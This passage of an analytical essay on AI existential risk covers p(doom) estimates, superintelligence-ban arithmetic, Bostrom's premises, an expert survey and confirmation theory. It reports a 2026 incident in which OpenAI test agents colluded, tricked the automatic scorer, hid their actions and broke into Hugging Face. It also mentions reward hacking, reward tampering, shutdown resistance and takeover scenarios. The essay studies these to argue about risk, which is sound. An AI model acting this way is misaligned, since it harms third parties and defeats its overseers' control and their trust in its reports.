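People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The table gives several prominent ones. Hinton's and LeCun's figures come from a Wikipedia list that Amadori and colleagues cite. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives Bengio's and Amodei's. Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

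| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Almost certain | Everyone dies, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% | Extinction from loss of control of superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano (2026) | "High risk" | An AI takeover within three years |
| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | A catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation |
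| Evan Hubinger (2026) | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Yann LeCun | Less than 0.01% | Extinction from loss of control of superintelligence |

Almost all of these people are estimating different events. Christiano's statement sounds closest to Yudkowsky's, but it is about an AI takeover, which need not kill everyone. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction, so someone can think a takeover is quite likely soon and still think humanity will probably survive.

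LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers extinction from AI less likely than extinction from an asteroid. Other sceptics refuse to give a number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, which counts against LeCun's estimate as much as Yudkowsky's.

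Near-certain doom remained a minority view in 2026, even among people who fear AI. Estimates that put the chance of doom between a few per cent and 50 per cent did become common, often from people who build AI systems.

### A ban at 5% and at 95%

The policy that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend has much wider support than their belief in near-certain doom. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. Early signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

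Going by the estimates above, neither Hinton nor Bengio is close to certain that superintelligence means doom. Signing the statement did not require near-certainty, because it listed extinction as one of several concerns, including economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties. Someone concerned only about jobs could sign it.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason magazine, objects that the bill reaches far beyond superintelligence.

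Advocates of strict limits often argue from moderate estimates of the risk. Gaydio reported that, in the week of Hubinger's post, the British politician Darren Jones cited the post when he asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to pursue a multinational treaty on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, proposes to halt the race to superintelligence. Its evidence includes Bengio's 20%, Amodei's 10% to 25%, and the 38% of researchers in the 2023 survey who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Someone who accepts these figures but rejects Yudkowsky's can still find the proposal reasonable.

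A simple calculation of expected losses shows why. Suppose a ten-year ban would halve the chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people. It would not remove the risk completely, because some developers might cheat and researchers might waste the extra time. Suppose also that the ban has a price, because superintelligence would have prevented one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Over ten years, the ban then costs 60 million lives. Let p be the probability of extinction without a ban. The ban saves more lives than it costs if

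p × ½ × 8 billion > 60 million

which is true whenever p is above 1.5%. At 5%, the ban saves 200 million lives on average, and at 95% it saves 3.8 billion. Both people should support it.

If superintelligence could instead have prevented half of all deaths, 300 million people would die because of the ban, and p would have to be above 7.5%.

| Probability of extinction without a ban | Expected lives saved by the ban | Net result if the ban costs 60 million lives | Net result if the ban costs 300 million lives |
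|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 million | −20 million | −260 million |
| 5% | 200 million | +140 million | −100 million |
| 25% | 1 billion | +940 million | +700 million |
| 95% | 3.8 billion | +3.74 billion | +3.5 billion |

Larger expected benefits from superintelligence would turn the person at 5% against the ban, but not the person at 95%. Support for a ban therefore shows only that someone puts the probability of doom above their own threshold. That threshold depends on how useful they expect superintelligence to be and how well they expect the ban to work, which signatories rarely state. The calculation also ignores future generations, and a person who counts them might support a ban at well below 1%.

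Before the Harvard talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the risk at 40% or higher. So more than a third of the audience agreed with the priority while putting the risk below 40%. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement.

The difference between 5% and 95% matters more when a ban requires large sacrifices. In the example, the person at 5% should accept the loss of up to 200 million lives, and the person at 95% nineteen times as many. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, a measure that is much easier to defend at 95%. Reason's complaint about the Sanders–Casar bill is also, in effect, about sacrifice, since prohibiting today's AI means giving up benefits people already have. Someone at 5% might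 reject that bill and still support the narrower ban on recursive self-improvement that Casar called a priority in November.

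## Were the original arguments accepted, or only similar conclusions?

People can support the same ban whether they put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% or 95%, and they can arrive at the same estimate for different reasons. One researcher might say 10% because a superintelligence could turn on its makers, and another because terrorists could use an obedient AI to design a virus. Only the first has accepted anything like Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's argument.

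### Four premises

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) retells Bostrom's best-known illustration of that argument. A superintelligence has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It might, without malice, kill people to stop them switching it off, or turn their bodies into paperclips.

The paperclip story depends on four premises. Under the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine can have making paperclips as its only goal. Instrumental convergence makes even this harmless-sounding goal dangerous. Because of the treacherous turn, tests by the machine's makers do not reveal the danger. The machine also becomes superintelligent in a sudden jump, so its makers cannot practise on slightly weaker versions and correct their mistakes.

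If any of these premises is false, people may be able to avoid disaster. The machine might realise that paperclips are pointless, leave people alone, fail a safety test, or resemble weaker machines whose faults people have already fixed.

Even together, the premises do not show that disaster is likely. The orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligence could have a harmful goal, and its developers might give it a good one. So Bostrom and Yudkowsky had to argue separately that human values are hard to specify.

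### Which goals does training produce?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2022 that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task should also be able to reflect on its goals and ask whether paperclips are worth making. A machine that can only find means to a fixed end may never be superintelligent in that sense. Defenders of the thesis answer that an AI could fully understand why people find its goal absurd and still have no reason to change it.

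Researchers can worry about misalignment without settling this dispute. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some results rather than writing in a goal, so they cannot be sure what a system has learned to pursue. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, explains how this can go wrong. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself.

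A philosopher who rejects the orthogonality thesis can accept all of this, because it concerns present training methods, not every possible mind. The panel therefore reached a conclusion much like Bostrom's, that capable systems may pursue bad goals, but from a more modest premise.

### Worried, but not by the classic argument

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how well they knew some of the ideas behind the early warnings. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the idea, but the detailed results show that 37% knew at least a little about it.

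Many more respondents agreed with the conclusion. The table gives their answers before Field asked them to read anything about AI safety.

| Statement | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% (78% in the abstract) |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
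| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and only 51% expected drives for self-preservation, at least 26% of respondents were concerned without accepting that premise. They may have been thinking of other dangers. One respondent said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it will come from rogue AI rather than from slow harms that build up in society. Another thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

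By the same arithmetic, at least 20% must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are generally overstated. These answers are compatible, because someone can think a danger deserves some attention and also that campaigners exaggerate it.

The 51% may not have accepted the classic argument either. According to the survey statement, such drives will emerge "spontaneously", which a respondent could take to mean that a machine will develop something like an animal's fear of death. Instrumental convergence doesn't require that fear. A machine with the goal of making paperclips has a reason to stay switched on simply because it can't make them when it is off.

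Field suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. The worry may also have come first, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included a few AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, who were well informed and worried.

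Another part of the survey tested Field's explanation directly. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts and then repeated the questions. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and one by Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough for Field to conclude that the reading had any effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is a weak test, though, and only 87 people reached this part. Field's explanation may still be right, but the survey gives it little support.

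### The summer of 2026

The best evidence about instrumental convergence came from an accident in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported an unusually automated attack on 16 July 2026 and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called the break-in the first real loss of control over an AI, although the immediate consequences were limited.

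METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions and reasoning, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages and helped one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

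The investigators found that the agents' most common motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them for cheating too openly. Some agents were after the answers to the test, which was the motive given in early accounts.

The agents were trying to pass a test, a goal as mundane as making paperclips. To do so, they sought information and access that nobody had given them, and they tried to hide what they had done. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. No human directed the individual steps, and nobody had trained the agents to want power for its own sake.

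The evidence fits less well for self-preservation. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. An advocate of instrumental convergence can reply that staying switched on matters only as a means, so an agent will give it up when stopping serves its goal better. That reply is consistent, but it makes the premise less useful for prediction. The UN panel's July report found that other AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to the news network Rudaw.

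The panel devoted its September brief to the incident. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

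The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI will remain controllable. It argued that people's success in stopping these agents does not show they could stop more capable ones. The panel saw OpenAI's neglect of basic cybersecurity as the obvious lesson, but it also raised the more serious possibility that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

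Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's emphasis on misalignment. They think it turns a company's negligence into a technical mystery and distracts from the existing remedy of making the company pay for the damage. They also warn against treating the text that agents produce as a record of real intentions. In their view, the harmful shortcuts were the logical route rather than a malfunction, because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules.

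This account of the mechanism is surprisingly close to Bostrom's. His paperclip machine also does what its makers built it to do, and the harmful steps follow logically from its goal. Tucker and colleagues disagree with the panel mainly about who is to blame and what to do, and a court could hold OpenAI liable even if the classic argument were entirely true. Their case is stronger on extinction, because the brief itself acknowledges that some experts dismiss such outcomes as highly unlikely, and a court can decide liability for a break-in without taking a position on them.

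### Does a warning count against "no warning"?

If the treacherous turn means that a misaligned AI always behaves well while people can still switch it off, the Hugging Face incident contradicts it. The agents misbehaved at a stage when people could stop them, and people did. They mostly tried to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. (The investigation covered a single week in July, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how well the company's safeguards worked.)

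Bostrom did expect accidents before the disaster, however. In *Superintelligence* he imagined a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic and a military drone firing at civilians. In his scenario, engineers fix the faults, smarter systems cause fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter means safer. The treacherous turn comes only when an AI is clever enough to see that good behaviour serves its purpose, so weaker systems should be expected to misbehave clumsily.

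If this defence takes bad behaviour to show that an AI is misaligned and good behaviour to show that it is hiding its misalignment, then nothing an AI does could count against the theory. To avoid this, the theory's defenders need evidence other than behaviour, for example from methods that reveal what a system is computing internally. Without such evidence, a fall in the number of incidents over the next few years would not help settle the disagreement.

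I think the incident strengthens the case for instrumental convergence and weakens the strict "no warning" premise, though how reassuring the warning is depends on how people respond to it. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The company at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that it later concluded the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI was wrong to still consider the problem mostly prosaic.

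More than two months after the attack, informed people still disagreed about whether it had shown bad security, bad training or bad management. Each diagnosis calls for a different repair, so a second try is less useful if people can't agree on what went wrong with the first.

The claim that humanity gets no second try can also hold without a sudden jump in AI capability. However slowly AI improves, developers will at some point build the first system that could defeat humanity, having tested only systems that could not. Gradual progress only gives people more time to prepare for what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Whether that time helps depends on how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger one, which nobody has established.

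### Other roads to catastrophe

The sudden jump has lost the most support of the four premises. Even among people who take an intelligence explosion seriously, most now expect it to take months or years.

Adamczewski showed in 2019 how much of *Superintelligence* depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and also found that people who dropped this assumption still worried for other reasons. Some kept misalignment as the cause but described a slower disaster. Others pointed instead to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that gradually erodes human values. Adamczewski noted that writers had worked out these newer arguments in much less detail than Bostrom's, and that the outcomes were rarely existential in scale. Someone might also have kept preparing for a sudden jump while thinking it unlikely, because it would be so dangerous.

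Christiano's version still involves misalignment. He expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI systems that are good at improving whatever people can measure. For instance, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crimes, and the AI might succeed by discouraging people from reporting them. Each system looks useful, and by the time people notice that the numbers no longer match what they care about, they may depend too heavily on the systems to take back control.

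*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work more cheaply, institutions lose a strong reason to respond to what people want. People could then permanently lose their influence through many decisions that each seemed sensible to the company or ministry that made it, even if no AI disobeyed its owner or seized anything.

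Kasirzadeh describes another slow route in her accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society over the years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission matters much. She calls the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover the decisive hypothesis.

In her example, set in 2040, fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each harm makes the others worse. Surveillance, for instance, provokes resistance, which governments answer with more surveillance. A society weakened in this way might not survive a shock that it could otherwise have withstood.

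The weakest part of Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Societies have recovered from wars, plagues and the collapse of states, so she has to explain why nobody could repair the damage this time. In Bostrom's scenario, the superintelligence prevents repair. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes her scenario. That definition seems too strict, since people could also lose control of their future over thirty years.

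The table compares these routes with the early scenario.

| Route | Must an AI pursue goals its developers did not intend? | Must progress be sudden? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scenario (Bostrom, Yudkowsky) | Yes | Yes in Bostrom's main version | One AI takes power and may kill everyone |
| Gradual failure (Christiano) | Yes | No | People lose influence to systems that pursue the wrong targets |
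| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | No | No | Institutions no longer need people or serve them |
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | No | No | A shock brings down a weakened society |
| Misuse | No | No | A person uses AI to cause mass harm |

Christiano's route could be seen as a slower and perhaps milder form of the early scenario, but gradual disempowerment, accumulative risk and misuse are alternatives to it. If researchers solved alignment, so that every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, the early scenario would become far less likely. Misuse might become more likely, because a terrorist could rely on the AI to follow instructions. Gradual disempowerment might also speed up, since employers would have even less reason to keep human staff.

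The rival arguments also suggest different policies. If the main danger is an AI that escapes, it may be sensible to allow only one closely guarded international project to build the most powerful systems. But someone who fears that a few people will use AI to free themselves from everyone else could see such a project as the danger.

A person can still believe in several routes to catastrophe at once. Terrorists might misuse an obedient AI in 2028, and a more capable one might escape in 2035. But humanity's future can be destroyed only once, so at most one of these routes can destroy it. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is possible only if no superintelligence has taken over by then.

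Kasirzadeh hopes the accumulative hypothesis will reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs. It might, but a critic who came to call surveillance an existential risk would have adopted the early writers' term while accepting very little of their reasoning.

### Eighty-one papers

Even in academic journals, many authors who warned of existential risk did not set out the classic argument with much care. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024, found 188 publications on existential or uncontrollable AI, and read the 81 that dealt with the subject in enough depth.

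Bareis and colleagues were unimpressed by the papers. Many authors made bold claims about accelerating growth with little support, or calculated the probability of events that nobody knows how to model. Bareis and colleagues think these numbers mainly make the authors seem authoritative. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, data centres and politics that AI depends on. Their authors wrote as if AI developed in isolation.

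Bareis and colleagues particularly dislike the story of a sudden loss of control. They see it as a rhetorical device that creates urgency by suggesting that humanity has little time to act, although people who tell it rarely explain which signs to watch for. They praise the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that growth in AI would run into physical limits and that extraordinary claims about an intelligence explosion need extraordinary evidence.

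Some of this criticism is already out of date. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers almost two years before the Hugging Face incident, which was a concrete example of agents escaping human direction. Chan and colleagues have since examined chips, data and training time as possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion. The review by Bareis and colleagues also leaves out most of the books and blog posts in which the early writers developed their case. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics of existential risk also seem to publish outside the databases they searched.

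Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers linked the loss of control to machines becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware. They rightly call this speculative, but the classic argument does not need it. Bostrom's paperclip machine would be dangerous because it pursues its goal effectively, whether or not it feels anything. Authors who expect danger only once machines become conscious share Bostrom's conclusion but reach it by a weaker argument.

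## When does evidence for a weak claim support a stronger one?

If new evidence convinces someone that AI carries a real chance of catastrophe, should they also become more confident that superintelligence would almost surely kill everyone? Philosophers have studied the general form of this question since the 1940s in confirmation theory, the study of how evidence can support a hypothesis without proving it.

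Suppose a strong claim S entails a weaker claim W, so W must be true if S is. For instance, "the card is a heart" entails "the card is red". In the case of AI, S is the claim that doom is nearly certain.

### A raven and a spring

In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, Hempel (1945) listed conditions that any good definition of confirmation should meet. One of them, the special consequence condition, is that whatever confirms a claim also confirms everything that follows from it. If footprints confirm that a fox took the hen, they also confirm that some animal took it.

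Treating evidence of some danger from AI as evidence of near-certain doom means reasoning from a weaker claim to a stronger one. Hempel called the rule that would allow this the converse consequence condition, and rejected it. Suppose someone sees a raven. The sighting confirms "this is a raven". Under the converse condition, it would also confirm the stronger claim "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds" (Hooke's law relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it). Under the special consequence condition, evidence for a claim also confirms whatever follows from that claim, so the sighting would confirm Hooke's law alone. The same steps would let any observation confirm any claim.

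*The Converse Consequence Condition and Hempelian Qualitative Confirmation* (1999) derives this absurdity from the converse condition and a much safer rule, that an observation confirms whatever it proves. Seeing a raven proves the sentence "this is a raven or Hooke's law holds", so it confirms that sentence. Hooke's law also entails the sentence, so by the converse condition, seeing a raven again supports Hooke's law, which is about springs.

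Hempel granted that scientists often reason from a weaker claim to a stronger one. For example, they count measurements that confirm Galileo's law of falling bodies as support for Newton's law of gravitation. He thought this worked because Galileo's law is Newton's law applied to objects near the Earth's surface. A real chance of catastrophe is not a special case of near-certain doom in that way, so his reasoning doesn't show that evidence for the first supports the second.

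A related shortcut is to treat evidence for one claim in a theory as support for the whole theory, and therefore for its other claims. *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* (2023) argues that this kind of inference is unsound. For example, evidence that AI research is speeding up may support the early strong claims about speed without supporting the claim that doom is nearly certain.

### Two meanings of "confirmed"

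The philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two meanings of "confirmed", as Yablo and Fitelson explain in *When Confirmation Transmits*. Evidence may make a claim probable, for instance more than 50% likely, which Carnap called firmness. Or it may only make the claim more probable than before, which he called increase in firmness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the difference with a positive test for a rare disease. Suppose one person in a thousand has the disease, and the test comes back positive for 99% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. A positive result raises the probability of disease almost twentyfold, from 0.1% to about 2%. The result confirms the disease in the second sense, but the patient is still probably healthy.

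I. J. Good insisted that evidence confirms a claim only if it makes the claim more probable. He thought nobody should say that evidence confirmed a claim if it lowered the claim's probability from 99% to 95%, even though the claim is still very probable.

Under Hempel's special consequence condition, evidence that confirms a claim also confirms everything the claim entails. This holds if "confirms" means making a claim's probability high, because a weaker claim is always at least as probable as a stronger one that entails it. Carnap showed that it fails if "confirms" means raising the probability. In a simple case from Yablo and Fitelson, someone draws a card and reports that it is black. The probability that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, but the probability that it is an ace stays at 1 in 13, although the ace of spades is an ace.

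They also construct a more extreme case, in which the strong claim rises from 1% to 50% while the weak claim falls from 99% to 50%. Something similar could happen if researchers discovered that AI is either harmless or deadly, with nothing in between. The strong claim, that doom is nearly certain, would become much more likely, and the weak claim, that there is a real chance of catastrophe, would become much less likely.

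In "Dragging and Confirming" (2012), Matthew Kotzen described when evidence that raises the probability of a strong claim must also raise the probability of a weaker claim that follows from it. This happens if the evidence makes the strong claim more probable than the weak claim was beforehand. The weak claim is always at least as probable as the strong one, so its probability must rise too.

Roche and Shogenji's *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* discusses Kotzen's example of a murder in a mansion. A detective is 20% sure that the butler did it and 90% sure that somebody on the staff did. New evidence raises the butler's probability to 30%. That is still below the staff's original 90%, so there is no dragging, and the staff's probability could rise or fall. If the evidence concerns only the butler, the staff's probability rises slightly, to about 91%. If it also clears the cook, the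 probability that another member of staff did it might fall from 70% to 50%, which would lower the staff's total to 80%.

Evidence for a weak claim doesn't by itself require raising the probability of a stronger one, because the weak claim's probability only sets an upper limit on the stronger claim's. Someone who gives a 30% chance to the claim that doom is nearly certain, and then learns something that leaves only a 20% chance of any real danger, must lower the 30%. But if the chance of any real danger rises from 30% to 90%, the probability of the stronger claim can stay the same.

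### Adding a claim about the weather

A strong claim is often a weak claim with something added. For example, someone might claim that AI could cause a catastrophe and that it will snow in Oslo next New Year's Day. Evidence for the first part makes the combined claim more likely, even though that evidence has nothing to do with the weather. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, or the tacking paradox. Error Statistics' *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)* (2013) presents it as part of a wider complaint that philosophers' accounts make confirmation too easy.

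One reply is that the evidence does support the combined claim, but only slightly. If the probability of AI catastrophe rises from 30% to 90% and the chance of snow in Oslo stays at 10%, the probability of both rises from 3% to 9%. That is a gain of 6 percentage points, compared with 60 for the claim about AI alone.

According to *Confirmation Theory*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed a stricter rule, under which evidence confirms a claim only if it makes every component of the claim more probable. By this standard, evidence of a real danger would not confirm that doom is nearly certain unless it also supported the additional claims that conclusion depends on, such as the claim that humanity gets no second try.

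Goodman's rule captures what many people probably mean by support, but a component is hard to define. If every logical consequence counts as one, hardly any evidence satisfies the rule, because an uncertain claim nearly always has some consequence that the evidence makes less likely.

### From 3% to 9%

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a patient with an infection of unknown origin who doesn't respond to antibiotics. Antibiotics kill bacteria, so their failure supports every viral diagnosis, including diagnoses that contradict each other.

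Suppose the doctor at first thought there was a 30% chance of a virus (W) and a 3% chance of one particular rare virus (S). After the antibiotics fail, the doctor is 90% sure the cause is viral. How likely is the rare virus now?

Since S entails W, S can be true only when W is. The probability of S is therefore the probability of W times the probability of S if W is true, written P(S|W):

P(S) = P(W) × P(S|W)

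In numbers, 3% = 30% × 10%. The same rule holds after the evidence, E, comes in:

P(S|E) = P(W|E) × P(S|W and E)

Failed antibiotics do not help to tell one virus from another. Once the doctor knows that the cause is a virus, the failure adds nothing about which virus it is. In the language of confirmation theory, W screens off E from S. So P(S|W and E) equals P(S|W), and

P(S|E) = P(W|E) × P(S|W)

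Dividing this by the first equation removes P(S|W) and leaves

P(S|E) / P(S) = P(W|E) / P(W)

The probability of the strong claim rises in the same proportion as that of the weak one. The probability of a virus has tripled, so the probability of the rare virus triples too, from 3% to 9%.

This also limits how much the probability of the strong claim can rise. The probability of W cannot exceed 100%, so the probability of S can grow by a factor of at most 1/P(W). For the doctor that factor is 3.3, so even proof of a virus would raise the probability of the rare one only to 10%. For someone already 90% sure of W, the probability of S could rise by at most a ninth of its earlier value.

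The same numbers could describe a person's beliefs about AI. This person is 30% confident in the weak claim that advanced AI carries a real chance of catastrophe, and 3% confident in the strong claim that doom is nearly certain. (Being 30% confident in the weak claim doesn't mean expecting a 30% chance of catastrophe.) Evidence that bears on the strong claim only through the weak one then raises confidence in the weak claim to 90%. Such evidence must be very strong, 21 times as likely to turn up if the weak claim is true as if it is false. Confidence in the strong claim triples, but the claim remains improbable, at 9%.

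The moderate view, that the danger is real but doom is far from certain, also rises, from 27% to 81%. It is nine times as likely as near-certain doom both before and after the evidence. People who hold either view can therefore welcome the evidence, but it doesn't favor one view over the other.

### When the strong claim loses

The calculation depends on the screening-off condition, which fails more often than one might expect. Roche and Shogenji show this with a card drawn from an ordinary pack. If a trustworthy friend says only that the card is red, the probability that it is a heart rises from 25% to nearly 50%. But if the evidence is that the card is a heart, the probability that it is red rises from 50% to 100%, while the probability that it is a diamond falls from 25% to zero, even though diamonds are also red.

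The second report contains more than "the card is red", and the extra information rules out diamonds. Okasha and Thébault show in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive inference?* that in cases like this, where people have learned something more specific than the theory implied, a successful prediction does not necessarily support the theory. Evidence about AI is nearly always more specific than "AI is dangerous", since it comes from a particular system doing a particular thing.

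Roche, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, uses a theorem of Shogenji's to explain why support sometimes fails to pass from one claim to another. When S entails W, the theorem reduces to

P(S|E) − P(S) = P(S|W) × [P(W|E) − P(W)] + P(W|E) × [P(S|W and E) − P(S|W)]

The first part on the right is how much the probability of S rises because W has become more likely. In the AI example it is 10% of 60 percentage points, or 6 points. The second part is how much the evidence shifts probability between S and milder ways for W to be true. It is zero if W screens off the evidence, and negative if the evidence favours the milder ways. S becomes less likely whenever the second part subtracts more than the first adds.

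Each of the five pieces of evidence in the table raises the probability of the weak claim from 30% to 90%, but they could have very different effects on the probability of the claim that doom is nearly certain. The numbers are illustrative.

| Evidence | Near-certain doom, if the weak claim is true | Near-certain doom overall |
|---|---|---|
| None yet (weak claim at 30%) | 10% | 3% |
| Danger of no particular kind | 10% | 9% |
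| Terrorists could misuse AI, which is unrelated to whether AI has goals of its own | 3.3% | 3% |
| Terrorists could misuse AI because even very capable systems reliably obey | 2% | 1.8% |
| AI systems develop their own goals, and attempts to correct them fail | 30% | 27% |
| AI systems develop their own goals, but attempts to correct them succeed | 5% | 4.5% |

Reliable obedience in AI systems reduces the risk of misalignment but increases the risk that terrorists will use them. A person who learns of this obedience should worry more about AI than before, but be less confident that doom is nearly certain.

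The row a piece of evidence belongs in depends on how likely the evidence would be if doom were nearly certain, compared with how likely it would be if the danger were real but moderate. If it would be equally likely in both cases, it supports the stronger claim only by supporting the weak one. The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to place. AI agents that seek forbidden access are probably more likely if alignment is nearly impossible, but agents that people catch and stop fit a moderate danger well. Two people could therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the incident raised or lowered the 10%.

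### Does near-certain doom entail the weak claim?

All this assumes that S entails W. As far as the probabilities go, it does, because if superintelligence built with present methods has a 95% chance of killing everyone, then it has at least a 5% chance of doing so.

However, someone can accept the claim of near-certain doom and still reject the weak claim, for either of two reasons. The doom claim is conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so a person who is sure that nobody ever will can accept it and see no real chance of catastrophe. The weak claim also says that reducing the risk deserves priority, which a fatalist who thinks nothing can prevent doom might reject. Neither exception applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect somebody to build superintelligence unless governments intervene, and who campaign for that intervention.

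The other strong claims do not entail the weak one. An intelligence explosion could end well, as I. J. Good allowed in 1959, and so could a decisive strategic advantage if the right actor held it. W therefore raises the probability of these claims by less, and may even lower it.

Suppose a person thinks an intelligence explosion has a 20% chance if AI is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is not. If they put the weak claim, that AI is dangerous, at 30%, the chance of an explosion is 13% (30% × 20% + 70% × 10%). If new evidence raises the weak claim to 90% and has no other bearing on an explosion, that chance rises to 19%. This is an increase of less than half, while the probability of near-certain doom triples. If the person instead thought an explosion was more likely if AI is safe, for instance because companies would then let AI systems do research unsupervised, evidence of danger would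 make an explosion less likely.

The weak claim does not entail the stronger one. Misuse is one of several routes to catastrophe, and it could make the weak claim true even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. A person can therefore be certain of the weak claim and still assign near-certain doom a probability of zero.

For the same reason, disproving the strong claim barely lowers the probability of the weak one. In the example, near-certain doom accounts for only 3 of the weak claim's 30 percentage points, so disproving it would lower the weak claim's probability from 30% to about 28%.

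### The motte and the bailey

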